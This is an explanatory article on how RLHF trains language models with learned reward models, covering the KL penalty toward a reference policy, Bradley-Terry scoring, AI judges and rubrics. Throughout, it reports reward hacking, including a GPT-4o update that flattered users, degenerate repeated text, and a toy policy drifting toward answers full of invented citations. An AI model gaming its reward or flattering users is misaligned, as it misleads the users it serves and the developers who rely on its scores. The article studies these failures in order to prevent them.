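# Learned reward models for tasks without verifiers, and the penalty that keeps a trained model near its reference policy

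## Training a model on tasks that no program can check

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on tasks where quality is a matter of judgment. People, or other AI systems in their place, compare the model's answers. A second model learns to predict those comparisons and uses what it learned to score answers. Training then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. The learned score only approximates what people want, and a model trained hard enough against it produces answers that score well but that people don't like. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the model's behaviour moves away from that of the starting model. The standard penalty is a multiple of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

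Some tasks need no learned score because a program, called a verifier, can check the answer. It can compare the answer to a sum with a key, or run unit tests on a piece of code. Nobody has a verifier for whether a summary of a news article keeps what matters, or whether advice to someone with chest pains is sound and clear enough for a frightened reader. ROUGE, a common metric for summaries, counts the word sequences that a summary shares with one a person wrote, but a good summary can use different words. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier work which concluded that training on ROUGE alone can damage quality.

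The obvious first approach is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people write good answers and the model learns to reproduce them one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. SFT usually comes first anyway because it teaches the model what an answer looks like, but it has limits as the only step. The training signal applies to single tokens, so a summary that swaps the plaintiff and the defendant counts as almost perfect. The model also learns by continuing text that people wrote, whereas in use it continues its own text, including its mistakes. Ziegler and colleagues argue that supervised training alone is not enough to correct the mistakes that arise this way, and that long dialogues make them more likely. The examples also don't show the model what to avoid. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) explains that RLHF instead works on the whole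 response, and its signal is that one response is better than another, which includes information about the worse one. Comparisons are also easier for people to provide, since many who could not write a first-rate summary can pick the better of two.

Reinforcement learning turns such judgments into changes in the model. Researchers call the language model in training the policy. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y. A reward model, which developers fit to human or AI judgments, takes a prompt and a complete response and returns one number, r(x, y). Each training step samples responses to a batch of prompts from the current policy, scores them with the reward model, and changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Two common algorithms are Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which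 limits how far a single update moves the policy, and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each response's score with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

### Proxy reward, true reward and over-optimization

The number the reward model returns is a proxy reward. It stands in for the true reward, which is the quality the developers care about but nobody can compute directly.

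A call centre uses a proxy of this kind when it pays its staff by the number of calls they close in an hour. At first this helps, because staff stop chatting and learn the common answers, so callers get through sooner. Once staff have made those improvements, the easiest way left to close more calls is to hang up on people with difficult problems, which raises the count but makes the service worse.

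Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use "over-optimization" to mean that, past some point, further optimization against a learned proxy harms the true objective. The behaviour that causes this harm is exploitation, or reward hacking, in which a model scores well through the reward model's errors. The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which Lambert quotes in two wordings. In Goodhart's own wording, a regularity seen in past data "will tend to collapse" when someone relies on it to control the outcome. The later, better-known wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

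Goodhart's own wording is more useful here because it describes how a statistical regularity tends to break down under pressure. Among the answers people ordinarily write, longer ones may well be more thorough, and a reward model fitted to those answers can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Once training rewards length, the regularity can fail because the policy can make its answers longer without adding anything else.

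Over-optimization is different from overfitting, though the two are easy to confuse. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. Lambert explains that an over-optimized policy really has improved at the proxy, but the proxy no longer tracks the goal. Testing on new prompts therefore doesn't expose the problem if the same reward model scores the responses.

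With GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the habit partly to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, where the reward had unintentionally favoured creature metaphors. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" rose 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of "goblin" mentions, and a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes. Each mention was harmless on its own, which is presumably why the reward favoured it and why the habit took a while to notice.

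Other reward errors are more serious. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that agreed with nearly anything users told it, and withdrew it three days later. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *Expanding on sycophancy*, OpenAI wrote that it believed this and other changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

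In RLHF, the reward model's scores are likely to become less reliable as training goes on. Developers often fit the reward model to judgments of responses from the starting model, so it scores that kind of text most reliably. Ziegler and colleagues point out that as the policy changes, the reward model has to score text unlike the text it learned from. Keeping the policy near its starting point should keep the scores reliable, but this requires a measure of how far the policy has moved.

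### KL divergence

Write ρ for the reference policy, a frozen model that the policy is to stay close to. It is usually the model that training started from, often the one that SFT produced. For a given prompt, the KL divergence of the policy from the reference is

KL(π ‖ ρ) = Σ π(y|x) · log [ π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ],

where the sum runs over all possible responses y. In words: take the logarithm of how many times more probable the policy makes a response than the reference does, and average this over the responses that the policy itself gives. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

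A toy case makes this concrete. A user asks for an opinion on a business plan, and only two responses are possible, a frank one and a flattering one. The reference gives the frank response with probability 0.9 and the flattering one with probability 0.1. Training has brought the policy to 0.5 for each. Then

KL(π ‖ ρ) = 0.5 · log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats.

The frank response contributes a negative term because the policy gives it less often than the reference does. The flattering response is now five times as probable as before and contributes a larger positive term.

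Exchanging the two distributions changes the answer:

KL(ρ ‖ π) = 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats.

Many people in the field speak of a "KL distance", but the term is loose. The distance from A to B is the same as the distance from B to A, while the KL divergence generally changes when A and B are swapped.

The order matters because the average is weighted by the first distribution. The two orders differ more when the reference rarely gives a response that the policy gives often. If the reference had given the flattering response only once in a thousand times, and the policy still gave it half the time, KL(π ‖ ρ) would be 2.76 nats and KL(ρ ‖ π) only 0.69. With the policy first, then, the divergence is larger when the policy often gives a response that the reference almost never gave than when the policy drops a response. In the original example, a policy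 that never flattered would have a divergence of only log(1/0.9), or 0.11 nats, while the opposite order would make the divergence infinite.

RLHF normally puts the policy first in the KL divergence, as KL(policy ‖ reference). This order suits the concern about exploitation, which is about strange text that the policy has started to produce. It is also convenient because the divergence is then an average over the policy's own responses, which training already samples.

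### The penalised objective

The standard objective is to choose the policy that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ ρ),

the expected reward over prompts and the policy's responses, minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy, also averaged over prompts. The penalty coefficient β sets how much reward a nat of divergence has to earn to be worth it. Ziegler and colleagues write the same thing as a modified reward for each response, r(x, y) − β · log [ π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ], which averages out to the expression above.

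Suppose the reward model in the toy case wrongly gives the flattering response a 2 and the frank one a 1. The table compares three policies at two settings of β.

| Share of flattering responses | Expected reward | KL from reference (nats) | Objective at β = 0.5 | Objective at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (the reference) | 1.1 | 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 0.51 | 1.24 | 1.45 |
| 100% | 2.0 | 2.30 | 0.85 | 1.77 |

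At β = 0.5 the half-and-half policy comes out best of the three, and complete flattery does worse than no training at all. At β = 0.1 complete flattery wins. The penalty has no information about which response is better. It charges for change of any kind, so it limits the damage from a wrong reward and the benefit from a right one alike. (The objective also has an exact solution, a reweighted copy of the reference policy.)

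Ziegler and colleagues write that the penalty keeps the policy from moving too far from the range where the reward model is valid, and that it encourages varied output. The penalty also helped define some of their tasks, in which they asked people to judge only the style of a text and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

### Where the penalty came from

The idea is older than large language models. In control theory, KL control studies agents that maximise a reward while being penalised for deviating from a prior policy. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, applied it to networks that generate sequences. They first trained a small recurrent network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note of a melody. Its tunes wandered, and 63 percent of its notes belonged to a stretch of excessive repetition. They then wrote rules of music theory into a reward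 (stay in key, resolve leaps, do not keep repeating a note), froze a copy of the network as the prior, and set out to maximise E[r]/c minus the KL divergence from that copy. This is the objective above divided by β, which the paper calls c.

Excessive repetition almost disappeared. A comparison network trained on the rules alone drifted until the frozen copy gave its notes a typical probability of about 0.026, roughly the same as a random choice among the 38 available actions. All three versions of the method that used the frozen copy stayed closer to it. In a listening study with 192 ratings, people preferred the melodies from these three versions to those of the original network. The listeners did not hear the rules-only network, so the study supports the method as a whole more than it supports the penalty.

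In a second experiment, Jaques and colleagues trained a model to generate drug-like molecules as strings of characters. They noticed early on that the model could earn reward by repeatedly writing the single-letter molecule "N", or by writing an implausibly long chain of carbon atoms, so they patched the reward by hand. With the patches and the penalty, the final model produced a somewhat higher share of valid molecules than the original network (36 percent against 30). But it tended to produce simple ones, and its mean score for drug-likeness, one of the qualities in the reward, fell from 0.68 to 0.42.

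Ziegler and colleagues, at OpenAI, kept the penalty from this work but changed most of the rest of the setup. Their policy was GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, and in their main experiments a reward model fitted to human choices replaced the hand-written rules. They also tested what happens without the penalty, by training a policy to continue passages from books with a classifier's score for positive sentiment as the reward. Without the penalty, the policy continued different passages with the same string of words, which included "These These These sound flowed instantly", and the classifier rated the results 99.97 percent positive. Replacing the penalty with a bonus for varied output only produced more varied gibberish, so encouraging diversity could not substitute for the KL penalty, at least for this reward.

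After training with the penalty and 5,000 human comparisons, the model wrote continuations that people preferred to the original model's in 86 to 88 percent of cases. Labellers also preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones, in 96 percent of cases for Reddit posts and 84 percent for news articles. But the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers favoured copied sentences as a quick sign of accuracy. A penalty for leaving the reference policy does not correct mistakes in the labellers' judgments.

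OpenAI went on to use the approach for InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions, and then for ChatGPT in 2022. Most large developers then adopted it. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still include the KL penalty as of 2026. The penalty has a smaller role when a verifier supplies the reward. In *Lecture 10* of the course that accompanies the book, Lambert describes recent recipes for training agents (models that use tools over many steps) that omit the penalty, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3. One reason Lambert gives for the smaller role is that verifiable rewards are much less prone to over-optimization than reward models.

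## Building a reward model from human or AI judgments

To build a reward model, developers usually take an existing language model, often the SFT model, and add a small layer that turns the model's internal state at the last token of a response into a single score. They then sample two or more responses to each of many prompts, ask people which response is better, and adjust the model until its scores predict those choices.

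The responses should come from the model that is about to be trained, or from a close relative, because models differ in phrasing and layout. Developers therefore can't buy comparisons once and reuse them forever. Lambert puts the price of a human comparison in 2026 at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and says a small contract with a data company costs about $500,000 over six weeks. Teams often discard much of the early data, collected while they and the raters are still working out the instructions.

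Raters often mark how strongly they prefer one response over another, for example on an eight-point scale, but most teams keep only which response was preferred. Meta used the strength of preference to train the reward model for Llama 2, then dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. Raters can also rank several responses to the same prompt, which gives more comparisons per prompt. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's labellers ranked between four and nine responses, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. These pairs overlap heavily, and the reward model overfitted when OpenAI shuffled them into the dataset as if they were independent. OpenAI therefore kept all the pairs from one prompt together in a single training step.

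The response that a rater chooses need not be a good one. Both may be wrong, or both excellent.

### From choices to scores

The standard way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It assumes that every response has a score, and that the probability of a rater choosing y₁ over y₂ is

P(y₁ over y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [ exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂) ].

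Dividing top and bottom by exp r(x, y₁) gives a simpler form,

P(y₁ over y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Training adjusts the network to maximize the probability of the raters' observed choices. The loss for one comparison is −log σ(gap), where the gap is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one.

Suppose the reward model scores two answers about chest pain at 2.3 and 1.2. The gap is 1.1, and exp(1.1) is about 3, so the model predicts odds of three to one, or a 75 percent chance, that a rater picks the first answer. If the rater picks it, the loss is −log 0.75 = 0.29, and training moves the scores further apart. If the rater picks the second answer, the loss is −log 0.25 = 1.39, and training moves the scores closer together, with a gradient three times as large.

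| Gap between scores | Predicted chance that a rater picks the higher-scoring response | Loss if the rater does | Loss if the rater doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1.1 | 75% | 0.29 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

If three raters in four would choose the first answer, the average loss is lowest when the score gap is log 3, or about 1.1. The gap is therefore the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the first answer to the second.

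Only the difference between two responses' scores enters the loss, so a single score has no absolute meaning. The reward model could add a different constant to the scores for each prompt and fit the data equally well. A response that scores 4 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than a response that scores 2 on another. This does little harm in training, since the policy only has to choose among responses to the same prompt. But the scale of the scores does matter, because doubling every score while holding the penalty coefficient β fixed doubles the weight of the reward against the KL penalty. Researchers who compare reward models therefore usually bring their scores to a common scale first.

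### How often raters agree

People who compare the same two responses often disagree. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a benchmark of answers to questions about images, used three expert annotators per item. In 61 percent of cases, all three initially agreed on whether an answer was correct. Clearer instructions raised this to 75 percent, and agreement about which of two answers was better rose from 63 to 75 percent.

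If all items were equally hard and annotators erred independently, unanimity in 61 percent of cases would mean that each annotator departs from the usual verdict about 15 percent of the time, and unanimity in 75 percent would mean about 9 percent. These estimates are rough because real items vary in difficulty, so disagreement will be concentrated on the hard ones.

How much this matters depends on why people disagree. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates noise, such as lapses of attention and unclear guidelines, from disagreement that reflects people's different beliefs and experiences. The Bradley-Terry model can use the second kind. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) explains that each label is usually assumed to be a random draw from the preferences of a whole population. If 75 percent of that population prefers one answer, two raters will agree only 62.5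 percent of the time even when neither makes a mistake, and the reward model learns from their disagreement to set the gap between the answers' scores at 1.1. But a single score can only represent the population's average, so it can't capture two groups that want different things.

Careless labeling mistakes distort the gaps between scores. If 95 percent of people prefer one response and one label in ten is flipped at random, the data will show an 86 percent preference, and the fitted gap will fall from 2.9 to 1.8. But with enough data, the order of the scores stays the same even with a good deal of random error.

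Preference datasets vary widely in label noise. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 3.6 percent of the labels are wrong in HelpSteer, a dataset of human annotations, and 47.8 percent in SHP, which infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments. Random labels would be wrong half the time, so the SHP estimate probably counts many close calls as errors, but the two datasets are still not interchangeable.

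### AI-labelled comparisons

A language model can make the comparisons instead. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022, was the first documented large-scale use of this in RLHF. Its developers wrote a list of principles, which they called a constitution. In one stage, a model criticised and revised its own answers using these principles, and the revised answers became SFT data. In another, a model received a prompt, two responses labelled A and B, and a principle, and the developers recorded which token, "A" or "B", it gave the higher probability. They fitted a reward model to these labels in the usual way. The general approach became known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

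The main advantage of AI judgments is their price. Lambert estimates that an AI comparison costs less than a cent, at least a hundred times less than a human one. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are consistent but biased. Collecting more labels averages out random errors but doesn't reduce a shared bias. For instance, language models tend to favour their own responses, and collecting more labels from the same judge won't correct this.

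Combining human and AI judgments seems to work better than using either alone. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduces a family of reward models, relabelled comparisons that people had already verified. AI labelling guided by human examples agreed with the verified labels more often than AI or human labelling alone. Lambert recommends starting with AI feedback and bringing in people as a project grows, and reports that many companies still regard their human data as a competitive advantage.

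### Using a judge directly

Developers can also skip the fitted reward model and have an LLM judge score the policy's responses during training. This needs no preference data, and developers can change the scoring criteria by editing the judge's instructions. But the judge has to run on every response, and a large judge takes far more compute than a small reward model.

The simplest judge gives each response a number, say from 1 to 10. It suits a first attempt, or a task with too little data for a reward model. But good responses tend to get similar scores, and if sixteen answers all get an 8, the policy learns nothing from them. Developers can get finer distinctions by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, or by showing the judge a reference answer.

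Judges that compare two responses don't have to decide what a score of 8 means. They are a natural choice for labelling data or for deciding which of two finished models is better. In training, however, comparing every pair takes many calls. GRPO might sample 16 responses to a prompt, which takes 16 calls to score individually but 120 to compare in pairs. The verdict can also depend on which response comes first, so careful users run each comparison in both orders, which raises the total to 240 calls.

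Either sort of judge can write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. This helps most when a response needs checking, such as an argument with several steps, and least when a quick impression is about as good. It is slow because the judge may have to write more text than the policy did. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, for example, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave their reasoning judges as many GPUs as the policy they were training.

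A reward model can judge better than a more expensive language model. On a 2025 benchmark, an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on comparisons scored 84.1 percent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5 percent as a judge.

### Rubrics

A rubric breaks the judgment into smaller ones by listing what a good response to a particular prompt should do, and a judge checks each item. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used these checks as the reward for reinforcement learning in medicine and science. Given each question and a reference answer, a language model wrote a rubric with 7.5 criteria on average and labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.

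One question in their medical dataset asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with severe metabolic acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is dangerous. The rubric has two essential criteria (applying the formula and recommending the safe dose), three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall.

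The reward can be a weighted share of the criteria that the response meets:

r(x, y) = Σ wⱼ cⱼ / Σ wⱼ,

where cⱼ is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 if not, and wⱼ is the weight. Gunjal and colleagues used weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls, so the weights in this rubric add up to 5.3. A response that applied the formula to the right patient data, but then advised giving the whole 780 at once, would meet one essential and one important criterion. It would earn 1.7/5.3, or 0.32. That is low, but a dangerous answer arguably should not earn partial credit at all.

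The alternative is to show the judge the whole rubric and ask for a single rating from 1 to 10. This worked better overall and takes one call per response instead of one per criterion. But with the weighted sum, developers can see exactly where a reward came from.

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GRPO. The single-rating version beat a judge that gave a number without a rubric by up to 31 percent in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. In a further experiment they trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

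| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers, no reward | 20.4% |
| Judge gives a number | 23.9% |
| Judge gives a number after seeing a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by AI without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by AI from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Adding either a reference answer or a rubric improved on the plain judge's result by about 8 points, and adding both improved on it by 12. Some of the gain attributed to rubrics therefore comes from the reference answers behind them, and people with good reference answers but no rubrics can get much of the benefit by showing the judge those answers. The AI-written rubrics did about as well as the human ones. The weights didn't help in a separate test, where removing the importance labels raised the score slightly, from 37.2 to 38.8 percent.

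These scores probably overstate the benefit of rubrics somewhat, because HealthBench also grades with rubrics, and in the main comparison GPT-4o-mini both supplied the reward and graded the finished policies. GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, is a more independent check. The gain over the plain judge there was much smaller, at up to 7 percent, but it suggests that the policy learned more than how to score well with one grader.

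Later work has reduced the computation needed for marking. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tried to get reliable verdicts from a model with only 1.7 billion parameters. Its written verdicts on each criterion agreed poorly with GPT-4o's, scoring 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then froze the model and trained a linear classifier on its internal state to predict GPT-4o's verdicts, which raised agreement to 0.84. The internal state apparently already contained much of the relevant information, but the written verdicts did not reflect it well. Training a policy with this classifier-based judge as the reward raised the policy's rubric score on science questions from 0.232 to 0.643. An 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote its verdicts got the policy to 0.594 and took 10.7 times as much judging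 time.

Rubrics suit tasks where an expert could say in advance what a good answer must contain. They work less well for jokes or poems, which can meet every criterion and still be dull. Rubrics can also supplement a verifier. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes work in which a mixture of verifiable and rubric rewards outperformed either alone. However, a policy can still learn to satisfy the wording of a criterion without fulfilling its purpose.

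### Where errors enter

The most basic problem is that comparisons contain little information about why a response was better. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) gives an example in which a user says that a presentation went terribly. One response is sympathetic and offers advice in bullet points, while the other is a clinical paragraph about the amygdala. People prefer the sympathetic one, but the label fits "sympathy is good" and "bullet points are good" equally well. Only further comparisons, with sympathetic paragraphs and cold lists, can separate the two explanations. With too little data, many such confusions remain, and training favors the easier way to get a high score.

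More data of the same kind won't help if the raters prefer the wrong thing. Lambert lists several common biases, including preferences for long answers, particular formatting, strong openings and flattery. Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60 percent of the time. The Bradley-Terry loss then trains the reward model to score the longer answer higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. At β = 0.1, a policy can increase its KL divergence by up to 4 nats to get that extra reward before the penalty outweighs it. A modest bias in the raters can thus become a strong one in the policy, because longer answers can earn the extra reward on every prompt.

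Length is easy to measure and correct for, but flattery is harder because raters usually don't know it is swaying them and their instructions rarely mention it. One possible precaution is to have one group of people write the prompts and another judge the responses, so that nobody judges a response to an opinion they stated themselves.

The remaining source of error is text unlike the training data. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, using a strong reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. They fitted one reward model to comparisons between responses from the policy they were about to train, and another to comparisons between other models' responses. The second ranked 76 percent of pairs correctly on other models' responses, but only 59 percent on the policy's own. Guessing would get 50 percent. The reward model fitted to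 the policy's own responses ranked 66 percent of those pairs correctly. Even that is not very high, presumably because two responses from the same policy tend to be similar. These figures are for the policy before training. Training changes its responses, so some developers collect new comparisons partway through.

### Testing a reward model before use

Reward models are usually tested on held-out accuracy, the share of new comparisons in which the model gives the better response the higher score. Public benchmarks do the same with standard sets of responses. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts, most of them written by real users and not previously released. The reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing gets 25 percent. Five parts of the benchmark cover factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and precise instructions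 such as "Answer without the letter u". The sixth uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and tests whether the reward model avoids strongly preferring one right answer over another. The best model scored 84.1 percent overall, but only 66.3 percent on precise instructions.

There are many more specialised benchmarks. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists ones for long documents, mathematical reasoning, images and individual users' tastes.

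Malik and colleagues found that a reward model's benchmark score predicted its performance much better in best-of-n sampling than in PPO training. For best-of-n, they tested 113 reward models by drawing 16 responses to each prompt and keeping the one the reward model scored highest. Benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the results. They then used 17 reward models to train policies with PPO. Low-scoring reward models produced bad policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 percent on the benchmark produced about equally good ones. Some of the top scorers did badly. These had been built on a different base model from the policy, or fitted to a different set of prompts. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model, instead of downloading the top scorer.

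Part of the explanation is that accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Best-of-n also uses only the order, so a perfectly accurate reward model is the best possible one for it. Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the gaps between scores. The further a response's score is above the average for its prompt, the more training raises that response's probability. If the policy's responses all score nearly the same, it has almost nothing to learn from. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the scores over the starting policy's own responses. Cutting the variance by a factor of a thousand raises this minimum time tenfold.

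They also tested this by taking the reward model that served as the true reward and squeezing its scores together without changing their order, which left it with perfect accuracy and a variance of 0.11. Over six passes through the prompts, training with it raised the true reward more slowly than training with reward models that had accuracies around 60 to 75 percent and higher variances. The example is artificial and concerns the speed of improvement. In longer runs, the less accurate reward models stopped helping sooner, and some may start to do harm. More accurate ones also tended to reach a given true reward at a lower KL divergence from the starting policy. So accuracy still matters, and an average of accuracy and variance predicted the early gains better than either did alone.

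A reward model can also get the right answers for the wrong reasons. Lai and colleagues compared two judges that write out their reasoning, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. They used each judge to train a copy of the same policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on independent tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. They also checked the judges' reasons against reference explanations. On one benchmark, RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 59 percent of its correct verdicts, compared with 40 percent for Qwen3-14B. Across the judges they tested, the correlation between accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy was only 0.22 to 0.38. It rose to between 0.92 and 0.96 when they counted a verdict as correct only if its reason was also sound. The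 sample of judges was small and included some they had trained to give sound reasons, so the exact figures may not apply to other judges. But rewarding a judge only for correct verdicts made its reasons worse in some cases, which is a good argument for reading a sample of them before using the judge to train a policy.

Finally, a benchmark may test the wrong thing. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) describes an experiment that used 17 reward models to train policies for tasks that depend on cultural knowledge. Scores on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10 percent of the variation in the results, compared with more than 60 percent for scores on a benchmark built for cultural knowledge.

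A few hundred comparisons drawn from the policy's own responses to the prompts it will train on are therefore likely to be more informative than a reward model's rank on a public leaderboard. Developers can use these comparisons to rule out bad reward models with little effort. To choose among the rest, they can run a short training job with each one and have people, or a judge that supplied none of the reward, compare the resulting policies.

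## What the penalty does to the policy

The penalised objective has an exact solution, which shows what a perfectly successful training run would produce. A small example makes it easy to follow. Suppose that a prompt has only three possible responses:

| Response | Probability under the reference | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.099 | 2 | 2 |
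| Exploit | 0.001 | 6 | −3 |

The reward model scores the ordinary and good responses correctly but scores the exploit far too high. The exploit might be an answer full of impressive but invented citations. The reference policy gives the good response with probability 0.099 and the exploit with probability 0.001, so its expected true reward is 0.099 × 2 − 0.001 × 3, or about 0.20.

### Deriving the best policy

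For a single prompt, the task is to choose probabilities π(y) that add up to 1 and maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [ π(y) / ρ(y) ].

At the maximum, moving a sliver of probability from one response to another can't improve the objective, so an extra sliver must be worth the same wherever it goes. Differentiating with respect to π(y) gives its worth as r(y) − β log [ π(y)/ρ(y) ] − β. The last term is the same for every response, so for some constant C,

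r(y) − β log [ π(y) / ρ(y) ] = C for every y.

In other words, the best policy gives all responses the same penalised reward. Solving for π(y) gives ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/β) · exp(−C/β). The last factor only makes the probabilities add up to 1, so the solution is

π*(y) = ρ(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z, where Z = Σ ρ(y) · exp( r(y)/β ).

At β = 1, the three reference probabilities are multiplied by exp(0) = 1, exp(2) = 7.4 and exp(6) = 403. The products are 0.900, 0.732 and 0.403, which add up to 2.035. Dividing by that total gives the ordinary response a probability of 0.44, the good one 0.36 and the exploit 0.20.

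Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof that no other policy does as well. Substituting π* into the definition of the KL divergence shows that any policy π scores

β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

on the objective. The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is zero only when π equals π*. In the example at β = 1, π* scores 0.71, the reference 0.20, and a policy that always gives the exploit −0.91. A neural network may be unable to represent π* exactly. The same formula shows that the best policy it can represent is the one with the smallest KL(π ‖ π*).

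Developers can't calculate π* directly, because Z is a sum over every possible response. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that even choosing the next token from π* would require a sum over every possible continuation. Reinforcement learning instead approximates π* by sampling.

When the policy is an agent, the formula must reweight only the agent's own choices, not the results of its tools. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a counterexample in which an agent has only one available action, after which a fair coin decides whether the reward is 0 or 1, so every policy has an expected reward of 0.5. Applying the formula to the whole sequence of events at β = 1 would raise the chance of a reward of 1 to 73 percent, although the agent has no influence over the coin.

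### Why the true reward rises and then falls

The best policy for the example at four settings of β is:

| β | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | KL from reference (nats) | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.900 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.757 | 0.226 | 0.017 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 1.5 | 0.677 | 0.282 | 0.041 | 0.26 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
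| 1 | 0.442 | 0.359 | 0.198 | 1.20 | 1.91 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.032 | 0.963 | 6.55 | 5.84 | −2.82 |

The proxy reward rises all the way down the table. The true reward peaks near β = 1.5, and by β = 1 the policy is worse than the reference, even though its proxy reward is nine times as high.

Training multiplies the good response's probability relative to the ordinary response by exp(2/β), and the exploit's by exp(6/β), the cube of that factor. When β is large, both factors are small, so the exploit stays rare and most of the change is improvement. As β falls, the exploit's factor grows much faster, and below about β = 0.87 the exploit is more common than the good response.

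Every row is the exact solution for its β, so the error comes from the reward model's score of 6 for the exploit, not from the optimizer. If the reward model had correctly given the exploit −3, a weaker penalty would always have been better, and the true reward at β = 0.5 would have been 1.71. The best β therefore depends on how wrong the reward model is, which developers don't know in advance.

Not every imperfect reward produces this curve. Khalaf and colleagues describe four possibilities as optimization gets stronger: the true reward can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then recover, or fall from the start.

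### The penalty as Bayesian updating

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the solution has the form of Bayes' theorem. The theorem starts with a prior, the probabilities someone assigns to a set of possibilities before seeing some evidence. It multiplies each probability by how well that possibility accounts for the evidence, then rescales the results to add up to 1. In the formula for π*, the reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the factor that represents the evidence, and π* is the updated distribution, or posterior.

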